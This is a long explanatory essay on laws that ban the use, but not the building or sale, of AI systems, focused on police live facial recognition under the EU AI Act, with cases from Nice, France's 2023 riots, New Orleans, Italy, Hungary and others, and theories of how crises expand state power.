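# AI systems that may be built but not used: do emergencies bring them into use?

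## Banning the use of a system but not the system itself

Some rules ban the use of an AI system for a given purpose but let people build, sell and own it. The European Union regulates live facial recognition by police this way, and AI companies put comparable limits on what customers may do with their strongest models. Such rules leave working systems available, which raises the questions of whether governments use them in a crisis and whether a ban on building them would have made any difference.

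The French city of Nice has faced this question for a decade. Live face matching needs cameras, software and a watchlist. The software turns measurements of each face in the video into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for the photographs on the list, and alerts an operator if two are close enough. In 2016 Nice had the cameras and, according to its politicians, the software. Around that year's European football championship, Marine Brenier, a member of parliament from Nice, told the prime minister in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that the city's system was operational and that he had only to connect the files on people who threatened the security of the state. She asked why he did not authorise it. On 14 July 2016 a man drove a truck into the crowd on the seafront and killed 86 people.

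In December 2018 the mayor of Nice, Christian Estrosi, asked for permission to use facial recognition to follow people on a watchlist, but the government did not authorise it, according to *La reconnaissance faciale testée pour la première fois au carnaval de Nice* (2019), a page from INA, the French broadcasting archive. The city ran a trial at its 2019 carnival. Its police claimed a success rate of 100 per cent, but the CNIL, the French data protection authority, found the city's report too thin to support conclusions, as the newspaper Connexion noted. After another attack in Nice killed three people in 2020, Estrosi again asked for a law that would allow facial recognition. Biometric Update's *French politicians call for face biometrics and AI surveillance tools* reported that neither attacker in the two most recent deadly attacks in France at the time seems to have been in a police database,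 so there would have been nothing to match. In January 2026 the *Nice* ruling of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that current law does not permit even the algorithmic analysis of images from the city's cameras at school gates.

So the ban on live matching stayed in place after two attacks. It is less clear what Nice could have switched on in 2016. According to the Tribunal administratif de Nice's *Ordonnance du 23 novembre 2023* (2023), the city told the judge in a lawsuit that it had tried BriefCam, a video-analysis product, during the 2016 championship but had never activated the licence for facial recognition. BriefCam's maker added that function only in November 2018. Either Brenier meant some other product or "operational" was an overstatement.

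### Where a rule can bite

Lawmakers can ban a system at several stages: research, building, sale, possession, putting into service (making it ready for its purpose) and use. The stage they choose determines what remains afterwards. A ban on building leaves at most a method that someone would have to turn into a product. Under a ban on possession, an agency that needs the system quickly must still find a seller. A ban on use alone leaves the cameras, software and staff in place, so the agency needs only permission to start.

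Most of the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act cover sale, putting into service and use, but the one on live identification by police covers only use, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. San Francisco's 2019 rule forbids city agencies, including the police, to use facial recognition, but businesses and residents may still use cameras that have it, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. In Australia, Adelaide's council planned a new camera network and passed a motion to keep the state police from using facial recognition on it until parliament had legislated, according to Biometric Update's *No facial recognition for South Australia Police on planned CCTV network*.

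A use-only ban is a rule that forbids using a system for some purpose but not building, selling or owning it. A stored capability is a working system, or one function of a system, whose use for some purpose is forbidden or switched off. For example, Biometric Update's *Scottish local authority switches off facial recognition citing legal, ethical concerns* reports that Falkirk Council in Scotland spent over £1 million on 76 cameras with built-in facial recognition and had that feature turned off. Activation is the first use of a stored capability for a purpose that was forbidden until then. Some cases are hard to classify. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that the Nice carnival trial tested a function and did not create an operational tool. A trial that does not search for anyone the police want is not an activation by this definition, although it does show that the tool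 is ready.

### One activation in detail

In the summer of 2023, French investigators activated facial recognition that was already in their video analysis software, and two official inquiries have described how. The software, BriefCam, condenses hours of recorded video so that investigators can search it by clothing, colour or direction of movement. The police began to buy it in 2015 and the gendarmerie, France's military police force, in 2017, to save viewing time. The maker then added facial recognition in an update, though nobody in the forces had asked for it. It gave users no particular notice and left the function on by default. By early 2024, 29 licences, 43 per cent of the stock, included the function, according to *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by three inspectorates.

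During the riots of that summer, investigators loaded photographs of suspects into the software, some of them from the national criminal records file. It found some of these people in street footage, but further inquiries cleared them and the police arrested none of them. Although the footage was recorded rather than live, the CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) held that the use was illegal. Duthe and colleagues attribute the lapse to heavy pressure to solve arson, looting and assaults on officials. The lack of a reminder to the gendarmerie probably mattered too. The head of the national police had reminded police services in February 2023 that facial recognition was forbidden, but the gendarmerie's leadership had sent no such reminder, and the CNIL learned of the use at a gendarmerie intelligence unit.

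The CNIL's remedy moved the rule to an earlier stage, from use of the function to access to it. The CNIL ordered the interior ministry to prevent use of the function. It suggested a lock that only an administrator could open, with an automatic alert if anyone did, but it preferred a version of the software without the function. By then, Canon, which owns BriefCam, had stopped selling the function in France.

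### Routes to activation

The riot case followed only one of the routes by which officials can bring a stored capability into use. They may also combine several of these:

- An exception already in the law: the EU ban on live identification by police has exceptions for narrowly defined situations in which the use is strictly necessary.
- An emergency decree: in March 2020 Israel's government issued emergency regulations that let the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, trace coronavirus contacts with phone data it had gathered against terrorism.
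- A new statute: for the 2024 Olympics France passed a law that allowed algorithmic analysis of live camera images, though not face matching, as an experiment.
- A new reading of an old text: in January 2023 the French interior ministry's lawyers concluded that a 2012 decree on police software already covered video-analysis tools, which the police had used since 2015.
- Use without a legal basis: the gendarmes' search during the 2023 riots.
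- Pressure on the supplier: in 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, fell out over the limits that Anthropic places on military use.

Some routes are more visible than others. A statute needs a debate and a vote, and a decree normally needs publication. But a ministry can reinterpret an old text internally, and illegal use may be discovered only by accident. In France, a November 2023 article by the investigative outlet Disclose prompted both inquiries.

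### Three questions

"Do emergencies bring these tools into use?" bundles together three things that evidence can settle separately.

New Orleans is not a clear case of a crisis bringing a banned tool into use, because police officers there were already receiving live face matches against city policy. The matches came from Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by a former police officer. It runs more than 5,000 cameras in the city, about 200 of which can match faces live against a list of some 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The network sent matches to officers through an app for two years, as Piper French (2025) reported in the magazine Bolts, until the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, stopped the alerts in April 2025. On 16 May ten men escaped from the city jail, and the manhunt drew on Project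 NOLA's cameras, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Kirkpatrick then cited the escape and the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street of 1 January 2025 when she asked the council to allow live alerts, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*.

City officers received the alerts for years with no emergency to justify it, and state police and federal agencies kept receiving them after the pause. The network was therefore already in use when the escape led to its role in a manhunt. The escape also did not lead the city to legalise the alerts. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the council member who had proposed legalising them withdrew the ordinance in August 2025.

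Whether a ban on building a system would do more in a crisis than a ban on using it depends on how long the system takes to build and how long the crisis lasts. *Bilan Reconnaissance Faciale*, Nice's report on its carnival trial of facial recognition, describes software that a company lent the city and that worked with the existing cameras, with no special configuration or further investment. Even if the law had forbidden Nice to own such software, a supplier could have delivered it soon after an attack. The camera network, which had 2,700 cameras by 2019, took longer to build, and no one proposed banning it. A ban on possession delays use only if it covers the component that takes longest to replace.

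A tool that officials switch on for a month and then switch off damages the rule less than one that stays on. Two common ideas about what happens after a crisis are the ratchet effect, the claim that powers gained in a crisis shrink afterwards but not to their earlier size, and function creep, the spread of a system from its original purpose to others. The French record so far is mixed. The gendarmerie unit that the CNIL inspected had removed BriefCam by March 2024, but the Olympic experiment has proved hard to end. Opposition members of the Assemblée nationale objected that a bill for the 2030 Winter Games would prolong it, and that many towns had bought such software illegally before the 2023 law. In New Orleans, the founder of Project NOLA told Michigan Public that the network still sends the police "unsolicited" tips.

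Banning the use of a system but not its construction does worse than banning both only if officials use the stored system and could not otherwise have obtained it in time. If they could have, banning construction would have changed little. If they stop using the system after the crisis, the harm from the weaker ban is limited to the crisis.

### Why famous cases mislead

"If you build it, it will be used," the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told Bolts about digital surveillance. The best-known cases seem to support this, but they are well known because somebody used the tool. Falkirk's cameras made little news. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* is about British councils that use the technology, and it mentions only in passing that some others own AI cameras with a facial recognition function they have not yet used.

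Published cases can greatly overstate how often stored tools are activated in a crisis. Suppose that officials activate 10 of 100 stored tools, and journalists write about 8 of those 10 and 2 of the 90 that stayed off. A reader who collects the published cases finds 10 tools, 8 of them activated, which gives a rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. In general, let p be the true share of tools that are activated, a the chance that an activated tool reaches the public record, and b the chance that an unused one does. The share of published tools that were activated is then pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), which equals p only when a and b are the same.

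Secrecy can make the use of a banned function look rarer than it is. The French inspectors, Duthe and colleagues, counted at least 563 uses of BriefCam since 2015 and found a single activation of facial recognition. That one activation is a minimum, because the software erases its connection logs after 365 days and the logs never recorded which functions a user had switched on, so the inspectors had to rely on what the services told them. Dividing by 563 also wouldn't show how often investigators resisted the function under pressure, since most of those uses presumably had nothing to do with an emergency.

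Each kind of evidence answers only part of the question. Legal texts show how a system could lawfully be brought into use and who must approve it, but not whether officials follow those rules. Theories of crisis government give reasons to expect use or restraint, but not how often either happens. Case histories from counter-terrorism and the COVID-19 pandemic can establish the order of events, including whether a tool existed before the crisis, and sometimes whether its use stopped. They cannot supply a rate, because historians mostly choose them for what went wrong. Cases in which people never built the tool, dismantled it or left it off partly correct for this, but they are harder to find, and the countries and tools differ in other ways too. Surveys and cross-country studies come closest to a rate, but they measure emergency powers in general or what people say they would accept, not stored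 AI systems specifically. The 2026 dispute over Claude is the closest match to frontier AI, but it is a single recent case, and the limits at stake came from a company's contract terms, which a customer can challenge in different ways than a statute.

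## The EU ban on police use of live facial recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibited eight practices when it was adopted in 2024 and has prohibited two more since December 2026. Only the prohibition on live identification by police covers use alone. Point (g) of the European Union's *Article 5* (2024) covers the sale, putting into service and use of software that infers religion, sexual orientation or similar traits from people's bodies. Point (h), on real-time remote biometric identification, begins with the words "the use" and mentions no other stage. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their taking part, by matching faces or other bodily traits to a database.

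*AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a European Commission official's presentation to national governments, lists five conditions that must all hold before the ban applies. The system must identify people (unlocking a phone with one's own face only verifies an identity). It must do so at a distance, in real time, in a physical place open to the public, and for law enforcement. The Act treats identification without significant delay as real time, so police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short artificial delay, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank.

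The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, interpret "use" as deployment at any time after a system reaches the market, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains. Even under this broad interpretation, a police force that buys cameras with live matching and leaves the function off has probably not breached Article 5. The article also does not require the force to remove the function. The CNIL preferred that remedy under French data protection law after the gendarmes' search of 2023.

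### Why the ban stops at use

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the AI Act rests on two such powers. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely in a single market. Article 16 lets it protect personal data, including data that national authorities process. The Bundesnetzagentur assigns the bans on live identification, biometric sorting and predicting individuals' crimes to Article 16 as far as they concern law enforcement. Everything else in Article 5 of the AI Act rests on Article 114.

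A power over personal data suits a rule on use, since selling a camera does not process anyone's facial data. But lawmakers could also have banned the sale of live identification systems by combining the two powers, as they did in the prohibitions on biometric sorting and crime prediction. Because the ban relies on Article 16, recitals 40 and 41 of the Act largely exempt police in Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from parts of EU police and justice law.

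The exceptions probably explain the narrow scope better. Gross contrasted three absolute prohibitions, which covered sale, with one that had exceptions and covered only use. If lawmakers want the police to be able to look for a kidnapped child with live matching, somebody has to build and sell the software. But a ban on sale can have exceptions too. The Act forbids the sale of systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers could have forbidden the sale of live identification systems to police forces in countries where no law permits their use.

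### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and their negotiators agreed on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, a documentation service. The list of prohibitions grew from four to eight over this period, but every version of the ban on live identification covered only use. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter on Article 5, describes the important role data protection bodies and campaign groups played in those years.

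| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Use | Use | Use |
| Who is bound | Law enforcement | Everyone | Law enforcement |
| Search for people | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | No exception | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing persons |
| Threats | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or of a terrorist attack | No exception | Same test for life and safety; for terrorism, a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable |
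| Suspects | Offences on the European Arrest Warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years | No exception | 16 offences in Annex II with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The Parliament's text was the strictest that any EU institution adopted. It removed all the exceptions and extended the ban to private users, but it let companies sell the systems. If it had become law, a city could still have owned a live facial recognition system and kept it switched off, as it can now. The Council's earlier text loosened the ban by dropping the word "imminent" from the exception for threats and adding threats to critical infrastructure.

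The final text is stricter than the 2021 proposal on searches for suspects but looser on terrorism. Its list of offences, in Annex II, is shorter than the European Arrest Warrant list that the proposal used. It omits arson, for example. The proposal required a terrorist threat to be specific, substantial and imminent. The final text accepts one that is "genuine and foreseeable", which can cover a whole tournament or a season of Christmas markets.

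### The exceptions step by step

The ban applies directly in every state that it binds, but a state benefits from the exceptions only through a law of its own, as Giannini and Tas (2024), in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification*, argue on the legal site Verfassungsblog. The procedure in Article 5(2) to (7) then runs as follows:

1. The state passes a law that selects from the permitted aims and offences and names the authority that will approve each use. It may select fewer than the Act allows, or none.
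2. The police assess the effect on fundamental rights. They describe the purpose, the length and frequency of use, the groups affected, the risks, the human oversight and the measures against harm. They also register the system in an EU database.
3. A judge or an independent administrative authority approves each use in advance, with limits on time, place and persons. The approval requires evidence that the use is necessary and proportionate.
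4. If it is objectively impossible to get approval first, the police may start without it but must request it within 24 hours.
5. If the authority refuses, the police stop at once and delete the data, results and outputs.
6. The police notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally, and the data protection authority of each use.

The Act gives police 24 hours to request authorisation but sets no deadline for the decision, so a manhunt that ends within a day may be over before a judge rules. If the judge refuses, the police must delete the matches, but this cannot undo a stop or search that followed from them.

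Nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based only on the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule comes from Article 14, which does not yet apply to these systems and lets national law exempt the police if the rule seems disproportionate.

Giannini and Tas object that the key terms are vague. The Act allows live matching only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", but in the hours before a feared attack the police may not know whom they are looking for. The Future of Privacy Forum treats terrorist threats as the one situation in which the single-target limit does not hold. If so, the limit is weakest in the kind of crisis politicians are most likely to invoke.

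### A city with live matching switched off

Falkirk, in Scotland, has cameras with a live facial matching function that is switched off. If a city in the EU had such cameras and its country had passed no law on the exceptions to the ban, police could not lawfully turn the function on after an attack until parliament passed such a law. No judge would have the power to approve its use, and the urgent procedure would not help, because it only postpones the judge's decision.

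A foreseeable threat is the simplest case in a country that has a law permitting live facial recognition. Gross gave the example of credible signs that terrorists may attack a football match. The police activate live matching at strategic points some hours before kick-off, so they have time to ask a judge. During an attack they could use the urgent route only if they had already assessed the effect on rights, because Article 5(2) lets them postpone registration in an emergency but not the assessment. A city that did the paperwork in advance can therefore switch the system on lawfully within minutes. After an attack, the police can search for the attacker under the exception for suspects, which covers terrorism and murder.

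Riots fit poorly within the aims for which the ban permits live facial recognition. To justify a live search after the French riots of 2023, a prosecutor would have had to present arson, looting and assaults as sabotage, organised robbery or grievous injury, which Annex II lists. Disease is not among the permitted aims, so police could not lawfully use live facial recognition to enforce a quarantine, as Moscow did in 2020. The ban would not cover a health agency that did the matching for its own purposes, but the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, would.

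The city could also hand its video to the domestic intelligence service. Article 2(3) excludes from the Act any system sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body does the work. The Act's prohibitions do not apply to such systems, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems, and the Council added national security. Under Recital 24, a system that intelligence officers use comes back under the Act if anyone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. But national security and law enforcement are hardest to separate in counter-terrorism, and the officials who run an operation are the first to classify it. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to what the service does.

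The police can get around the ban more easily by using recorded footage. The Act classes later matching as high-risk, so it is lawful under certain conditions. Giannini and Tas compare these rules with those for live matching. For recorded footage, the police may request approval up to 48 hours after the use without showing urgency, and they need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time. Giannini and Tas argue that later matching may intrude more than live matching, because it draws on more data and has more time to process it. If a march lasted an afternoon, a search that evening would give the police most of the names, but it would not let them stop someone at the scene.

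A private operator could run the matching instead of the police. Gross cited the Danish football club Brøndby, which has matched faces outside its stadium since 2019 to keep out banned supporters, as an example of use that the ban does not cover. But *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the law already prohibits such use by anyone other than the police. The Act does cover those who act on behalf of the police, but it is unclear whether that includes a network like Project NOLA in New Orleans, which sends officers tips that they did not request.

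Article 46 could let a city that has no matching function get one quickly in an emergency. High-risk systems normally need a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's technical requirements, before a maker may sell them. Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can let a system into service before the check is complete, for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases, the police can put the system into service first and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system and discard the results. The article suspends only the product check, so police would still need a permitted aim, a national law and a judge's approval for live matching. Forbidding a city to own the software would delay its use less than one might expect, since a supplier could lawfully deliver an unchecked product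 during a crisis.

### What the 2026 postponement means for makers

Because the ban does not restrict sale, makers of live identification systems mainly have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover training data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, but EDRi points out that biometric systems need third-party testing. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026.

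The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and left point (h) unchanged. So for 34 months, from February 2025 to December 2027, the Act restricts police use of live identification but imposes no high-risk duties on the companies that sell it to them.

The postponement has effects beyond 2027 because of Article 111(2). A system sold or put into service before the new date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If it is intended for public authorities, its makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys a system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone can therefore keep it for almost three years without anyone checking it against the Act. The 2030 deadline was already in the 2024 text, but the postponement gives makers 16 more months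 to sell under the old conditions. After December 2027, an update like the one that added face matching to BriefCam would probably count as a significant change and end the grace period.

The postponement also delays Article 27 until December 2027, although Article 5(2) has required police to do a rights assessment "as provided for in Article 27" since February 2025. The sensible reading is that police who want to use an exception must still do the assessment. They have had little guidance, since the Commission had not published its template when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote. The approval rule for recorded footage is in the same postponed part of the Act. Antigone, an Italian association for rights in the penal system, concluded that the delay makes strict national rules more important.

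### A ban that reaches the seller

The Digital Omnibus also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover "nudification" systems, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed either prohibition, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council and the Parliament each added a version in their negotiating positions.

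The new prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not building it. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus leaves providers free to develop the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. A maker breaks the rule if the forbidden output is the system's intended purpose, or if that output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The recital's examples of such measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

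So the maker of an image generator must lock the forbidden function before selling the product. The maker of a camera system has no such duty for live face matching and may deliver it switched on, as BriefCam did with its face search. If lawmakers applied the image rule to cameras, a supplier would have to ship live matching locked and respond when somebody got round the lock. Lawmakers treated the two differently because they saw almost no legitimate use for the images, apart from narrow legal defences, but wanted to keep live matching available for kidnappings and attacks. A lock that opens only with a judge's approval would keep it available for those cases while preventing unapproved use. The CNIL suggested something close to this, an administrator's lock with an automatic alert.

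### What states have done

Italy is the fullest example of a state that opted in. From December 2021 to the end of 2025 it had a moratorium on installing or using facial recognition cameras in public places, which went further than the EU ban but exempted police work that the data protection authority had approved. In June 2026 a draft decree to implement the AI Act, *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), reached parliament, and its first part covered police. According to *AI Act all'italiana* (Padella, 2026), a critical commentary, Article 8 of the draft allowed live identification to prevent crime and to search for people, and the draft also provided for face databases of everyone who attended certain public events.

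At the end of July a Commission spokesperson said there was "a clear ban" on facial recognition in public spaces, and a committee of the lower house postponed its vote, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). The cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August, as Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported. The decree kept the same structure for facial recognition but added safeguards, which Vinciguerra describes in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026). A prosecutor and a judge both have a role in approving use, and the police may not keep a permanent biometric archive. After a crime, they may use matching only to confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion.

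The rule for squares, stadiums and marches lets the police hold facial recognition in reserve. They may keep footage, but may run facial recognition on it only if a crime occurs, and they must delete the images after seven days. The first draft would have let them have a database of faces in advance. The police can no longer have that, but they still keep footage from which software could produce one, so the main safeguards are the deletion deadline and the judge.

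Italy had switched on live facial recognition by 1 October 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, Biometric Update). That was 99 days after the draft reached parliament. The government used an ordinary implementing decree, not an emergency power. The speed suggests that a lack of permission had delayed deployment more than technology had.

Germany's federal states handle most policing. Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 its police began live matching in the district around Frankfurt's main station, with a judge's order, to find missing people and victims of abduction and to prevent terrorist attacks. The Czech police, by contrast, switched off live matching at Prague airport in August 2025 after running it since 2018. Czech digital rights campaigners credited the AI Act.

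In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that conflict with the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, and let the police identify participants with facial recognition. No attack or disaster had prompted the law, and its obvious target was Budapest Pride. Taking part became a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. No exception in point (h) covers this offence, since Annex II lists only serious crimes, so the measure is compatible with the ban only if the matching is not live. Hungary's system compares still images that the police submit to a forensic institute, but rights groups argued that matching during a march or soon after it is effectively live. The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with well over 100,000 people, and the police later announced that they would not fine participants.

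France's 2023 law for the Olympics allowed software to look for eight kinds of event in live video, such as an abandoned object, a fire, a fall or a dangerous density of people. The AI Act's ban does not apply to this software because it does not identify anyone. The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament added an extension to a transport security bill, but in April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, struck the extension down because it had no link to that bill. The bill for the 2030 Winter Games then included a new extension, to the end of 2027. The experiment gives the police cameras, servers and trained operators, and a supplier could add face matching to the system.

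Attacks have prompted proposals quickly but changed the law less often. After each attack in Nice, the city's politicians asked for live facial matching and did not get it. In Solingen, in western Germany, a man stabbed three people to death at a festival in August 2024. Within a week, the federal government proposed letting federal police compare photographs of suspects with images on the open internet. This would be a search of stored pictures, so it would not change the ban on live recognition. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the bill in October, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, refused its consent the same day. These published cases do not establish how often attacks change the law, but they show that opponents have time to organise when only a legislature can change a rule.

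Britain is outside the EU and has no such ban. Police there already use live facial recognition, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, plans a statute that gives them specific powers and duties, with a new independent body to monitor compliance. One of its stated purposes is to support the adoption of new surveillance technologies. In a crisis, British police could expand their use of a tool they already know well, whereas police in the EU, at least in countries that have not opted in, would have to start using it.

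### Do the exceptions undo the ban?

Civil-society groups argue that the ban's exceptions let states prepare for the surveillance it forbids. EDRi called the prohibitions on biometric surveillance "full of holes" and warned that the Act could become a blueprint for mass surveillance. It noted in May 2024 that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. On this view, the exceptions do harm even if police rarely invoke them. To be ready for a kidnapping or an attack, a state needs cameras, software, watchlists and trained staff in place all year, and companies can sell the equipment. Once these are in place, a later government needs only a vote to widen the list of permitted aims.

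Giannini and Tas add that the safeguards are weak. The register of police systems is not public, so outsiders cannot count the uses, and outside groups have no part in the rights assessment. Member states also define the listed crimes differently, so the same search could be legal in one country and illegal in another.

Defenders of the Act reply that judicial control separates a targeted search from mass surveillance. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the overlapping requirements as deliberately designed to keep lawful deployments rare and supervised by outsiders. Italy's deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, defended the Italian decree by saying that a prosecutor or judge always reviews the use and that "the machine decides nothing", as Vinciguerra quotes him. A more practical argument is that if police have no lawful way to use live matching when a child disappears, they may use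 it unlawfully, or parliament may hastily pass a broader law. An exception written in advance includes limits that a law written after an attack might lack.

The two sides disagree mostly about how well the controls will hold, and the early evidence is thin. Italy and Hesse fit EDRi's prediction that states would take up the exceptions, and EDRi's observation about EU countries is already out of date. Italy also fits the other side's reply, since pressure from Brussels and within the governing coalition narrowed the decree before anyone switched the system on. Prague is evidence for the ban, because a working system there was switched off. Nobody has yet published enough about individual authorisations to show whether judges refuse any.

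Enforcement is the weaker part of the defenders' case. A year after the prohibitions began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series. The Act lets each state decide whether its public authorities can be fined. The older data protection rules have had more effect. In Austria the police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation against an innocent person. The data protection authority found this unlawful, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the group that filed the complaint. The complaint succeeded because the person affected found out about the search, whereas a passer-by whose face a live system scans and discards would normally never find out.

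## Why a crisis might bring a forbidden tool into use, and why it might not

The dispute over the AI Act's exceptions depends on how officials, judges and voters behave when they are afraid, which historians and lawyers argued about long before the police had face matching. Phillip Lipscy's *COVID-19 and the Politics of Crisis* defines a crisis by threat, uncertainty and time pressure. Time pressure favors tools that have already been built, because people who must act today choose from what they have.

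### When the crisis begins

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave the best-known account in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which traces much of the growth of the US government to wars and depressions. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, restated the argument during the financial crisis. It runs as follows:

1. In normal times, nearly every important proposal has organised opponents who can block or weaken it.
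2. In a crisis, a frightened public demands that the government do something, has little idea what, and trusts officials to choose.
3. Officials and interest groups already have plans that they could not get through before, and they put these forward.
4. After the crisis, the people who gained from the new measures fight harder to keep them than they fought to obtain them.

Higgs concludes that government shrinks after a crisis but stays larger than it would have been without one, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

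He compares the ready-made plans to goods on a shelf. His example is the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law that Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he describes as mostly a collection of provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted. A forbidden camera function resembles such a plan, since its supporters have so far lost the argument. It also takes less work to start, because the cameras are already installed.

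A legal power can also go unused until a crisis. In August 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Congress added a clause to an army spending act letting the president take control of transport systems in wartime. Sixteen months later the government used it to take over the railroads. Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, quotes the passage at length.

The best-known critics of the ratchet, the US law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, accept that emergencies widen what is politically possible. Their paper *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) follows the legal scholar Mark Tushnet in separating two ways this can happen. An emergency can bring new information, as when the 2001 attacks showed that airline security had wrongly assumed that hijackers wanted to live and could not fly a plane. It can also weaken opposition to something officials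 already wanted. Nice looks like the second case. Its politicians asked for live matching both before and after the attack of July 2016, so the attack strengthened their political position but gave them little new information about whether the tool would work.

In Higgs's theory, a crisis expands government only if the public regards government as the first place to turn. In the 1890s most Americans did not, and Lanke's extracts describe a federal government that had no interest in work relief or farm price-fixing during a depression but intervened vigorously in labour disturbances in Chicago. Public opinion therefore affects which tools officials use, and a population that accepts a curfew might still refuse the cameras.

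Officials may also hold back because they fear the consequences for themselves. In *Chaos and Rules*, which covers violent crises but not economic ones or natural disasters, the law professor Oren Gross (2003) says he thinks governments break even absolute bans when they believe the nation's safety requires it. He expects, for example, that police would torture a prisoner if they were certain she had hidden a bomb in a shopping mall. He would still keep the ban absolute, because he thinks an exception for such cases would contaminate the rest of the legal system. Officials who broke the ban would have to admit it openly, and the public would decide afterwards whether to punish them or approve. Officials would have a reason to hesitate because they could not know the public's decision in advance.

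The AI Act instead writes its exceptions down in advance. The French gendarmes who searched for rioters' faces in 2023 had no exception to rely on, which makes their case closer to the one Gross describes, but they did not disclose what they had done. Gross's deterrent fails without disclosure, and it is weak when software keeps no record of which functions people use.

### When the crisis ends

Higgs draws the ratchet as a curve with five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. The vertical axis is the logarithm of an index that combines the size, scope and power of government. He compares the end of the curve with the path government would have followed without the crisis. A power can therefore shrink a great deal after a war and still leave a ratchet, but finding the ratchet requires an estimate of what would have happened without the war.

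In his account, people who would lose out if the level fell keep it up, and agencies look for new missions. The War Finance Corporation steered capital to priority industries in the First World War and financed exports afterwards. The Emergency Fleet Corporation kept building ships after the armistice and then became a government shipping line. For a surveillance tool, the people with something to lose would be the supplier, the unit that runs it and the officials who signed the contract.

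Gross argues that something similar happens to law. Governments that ask for emergency powers assume they can keep them separate from ordinary law by limiting them to a period, a region or a group of people. He thinks this separation fails because legislatures renew temporary laws, officials get used to working with fewer limits, and judges apply rulings from terrorism cases to ordinary ones. The next government to face a crisis starts from the measures already taken and adds to them, so Gross concludes that emergency powers eventually become ordinary ones.

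Gross gives examples from several countries. In 1988 the British government restricted the right to silence in Northern Ireland, citing terrorism, although the order covered every suspect there. In 1994 Parliament copied the restrictions almost word for word into the law of England and Wales. In Israel, Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, said in 1951 that the emergency regulations left over from British rule were Nazi and tyrannical. His own government later declared that the state could not give up special measures of this kind. Israeli governments also have a separate power to issue emergency regulations. They first used it mainly for security, but since 1974 they have used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. Gross chose these powers because they lasted, so they show that normalisation happens but not how often.

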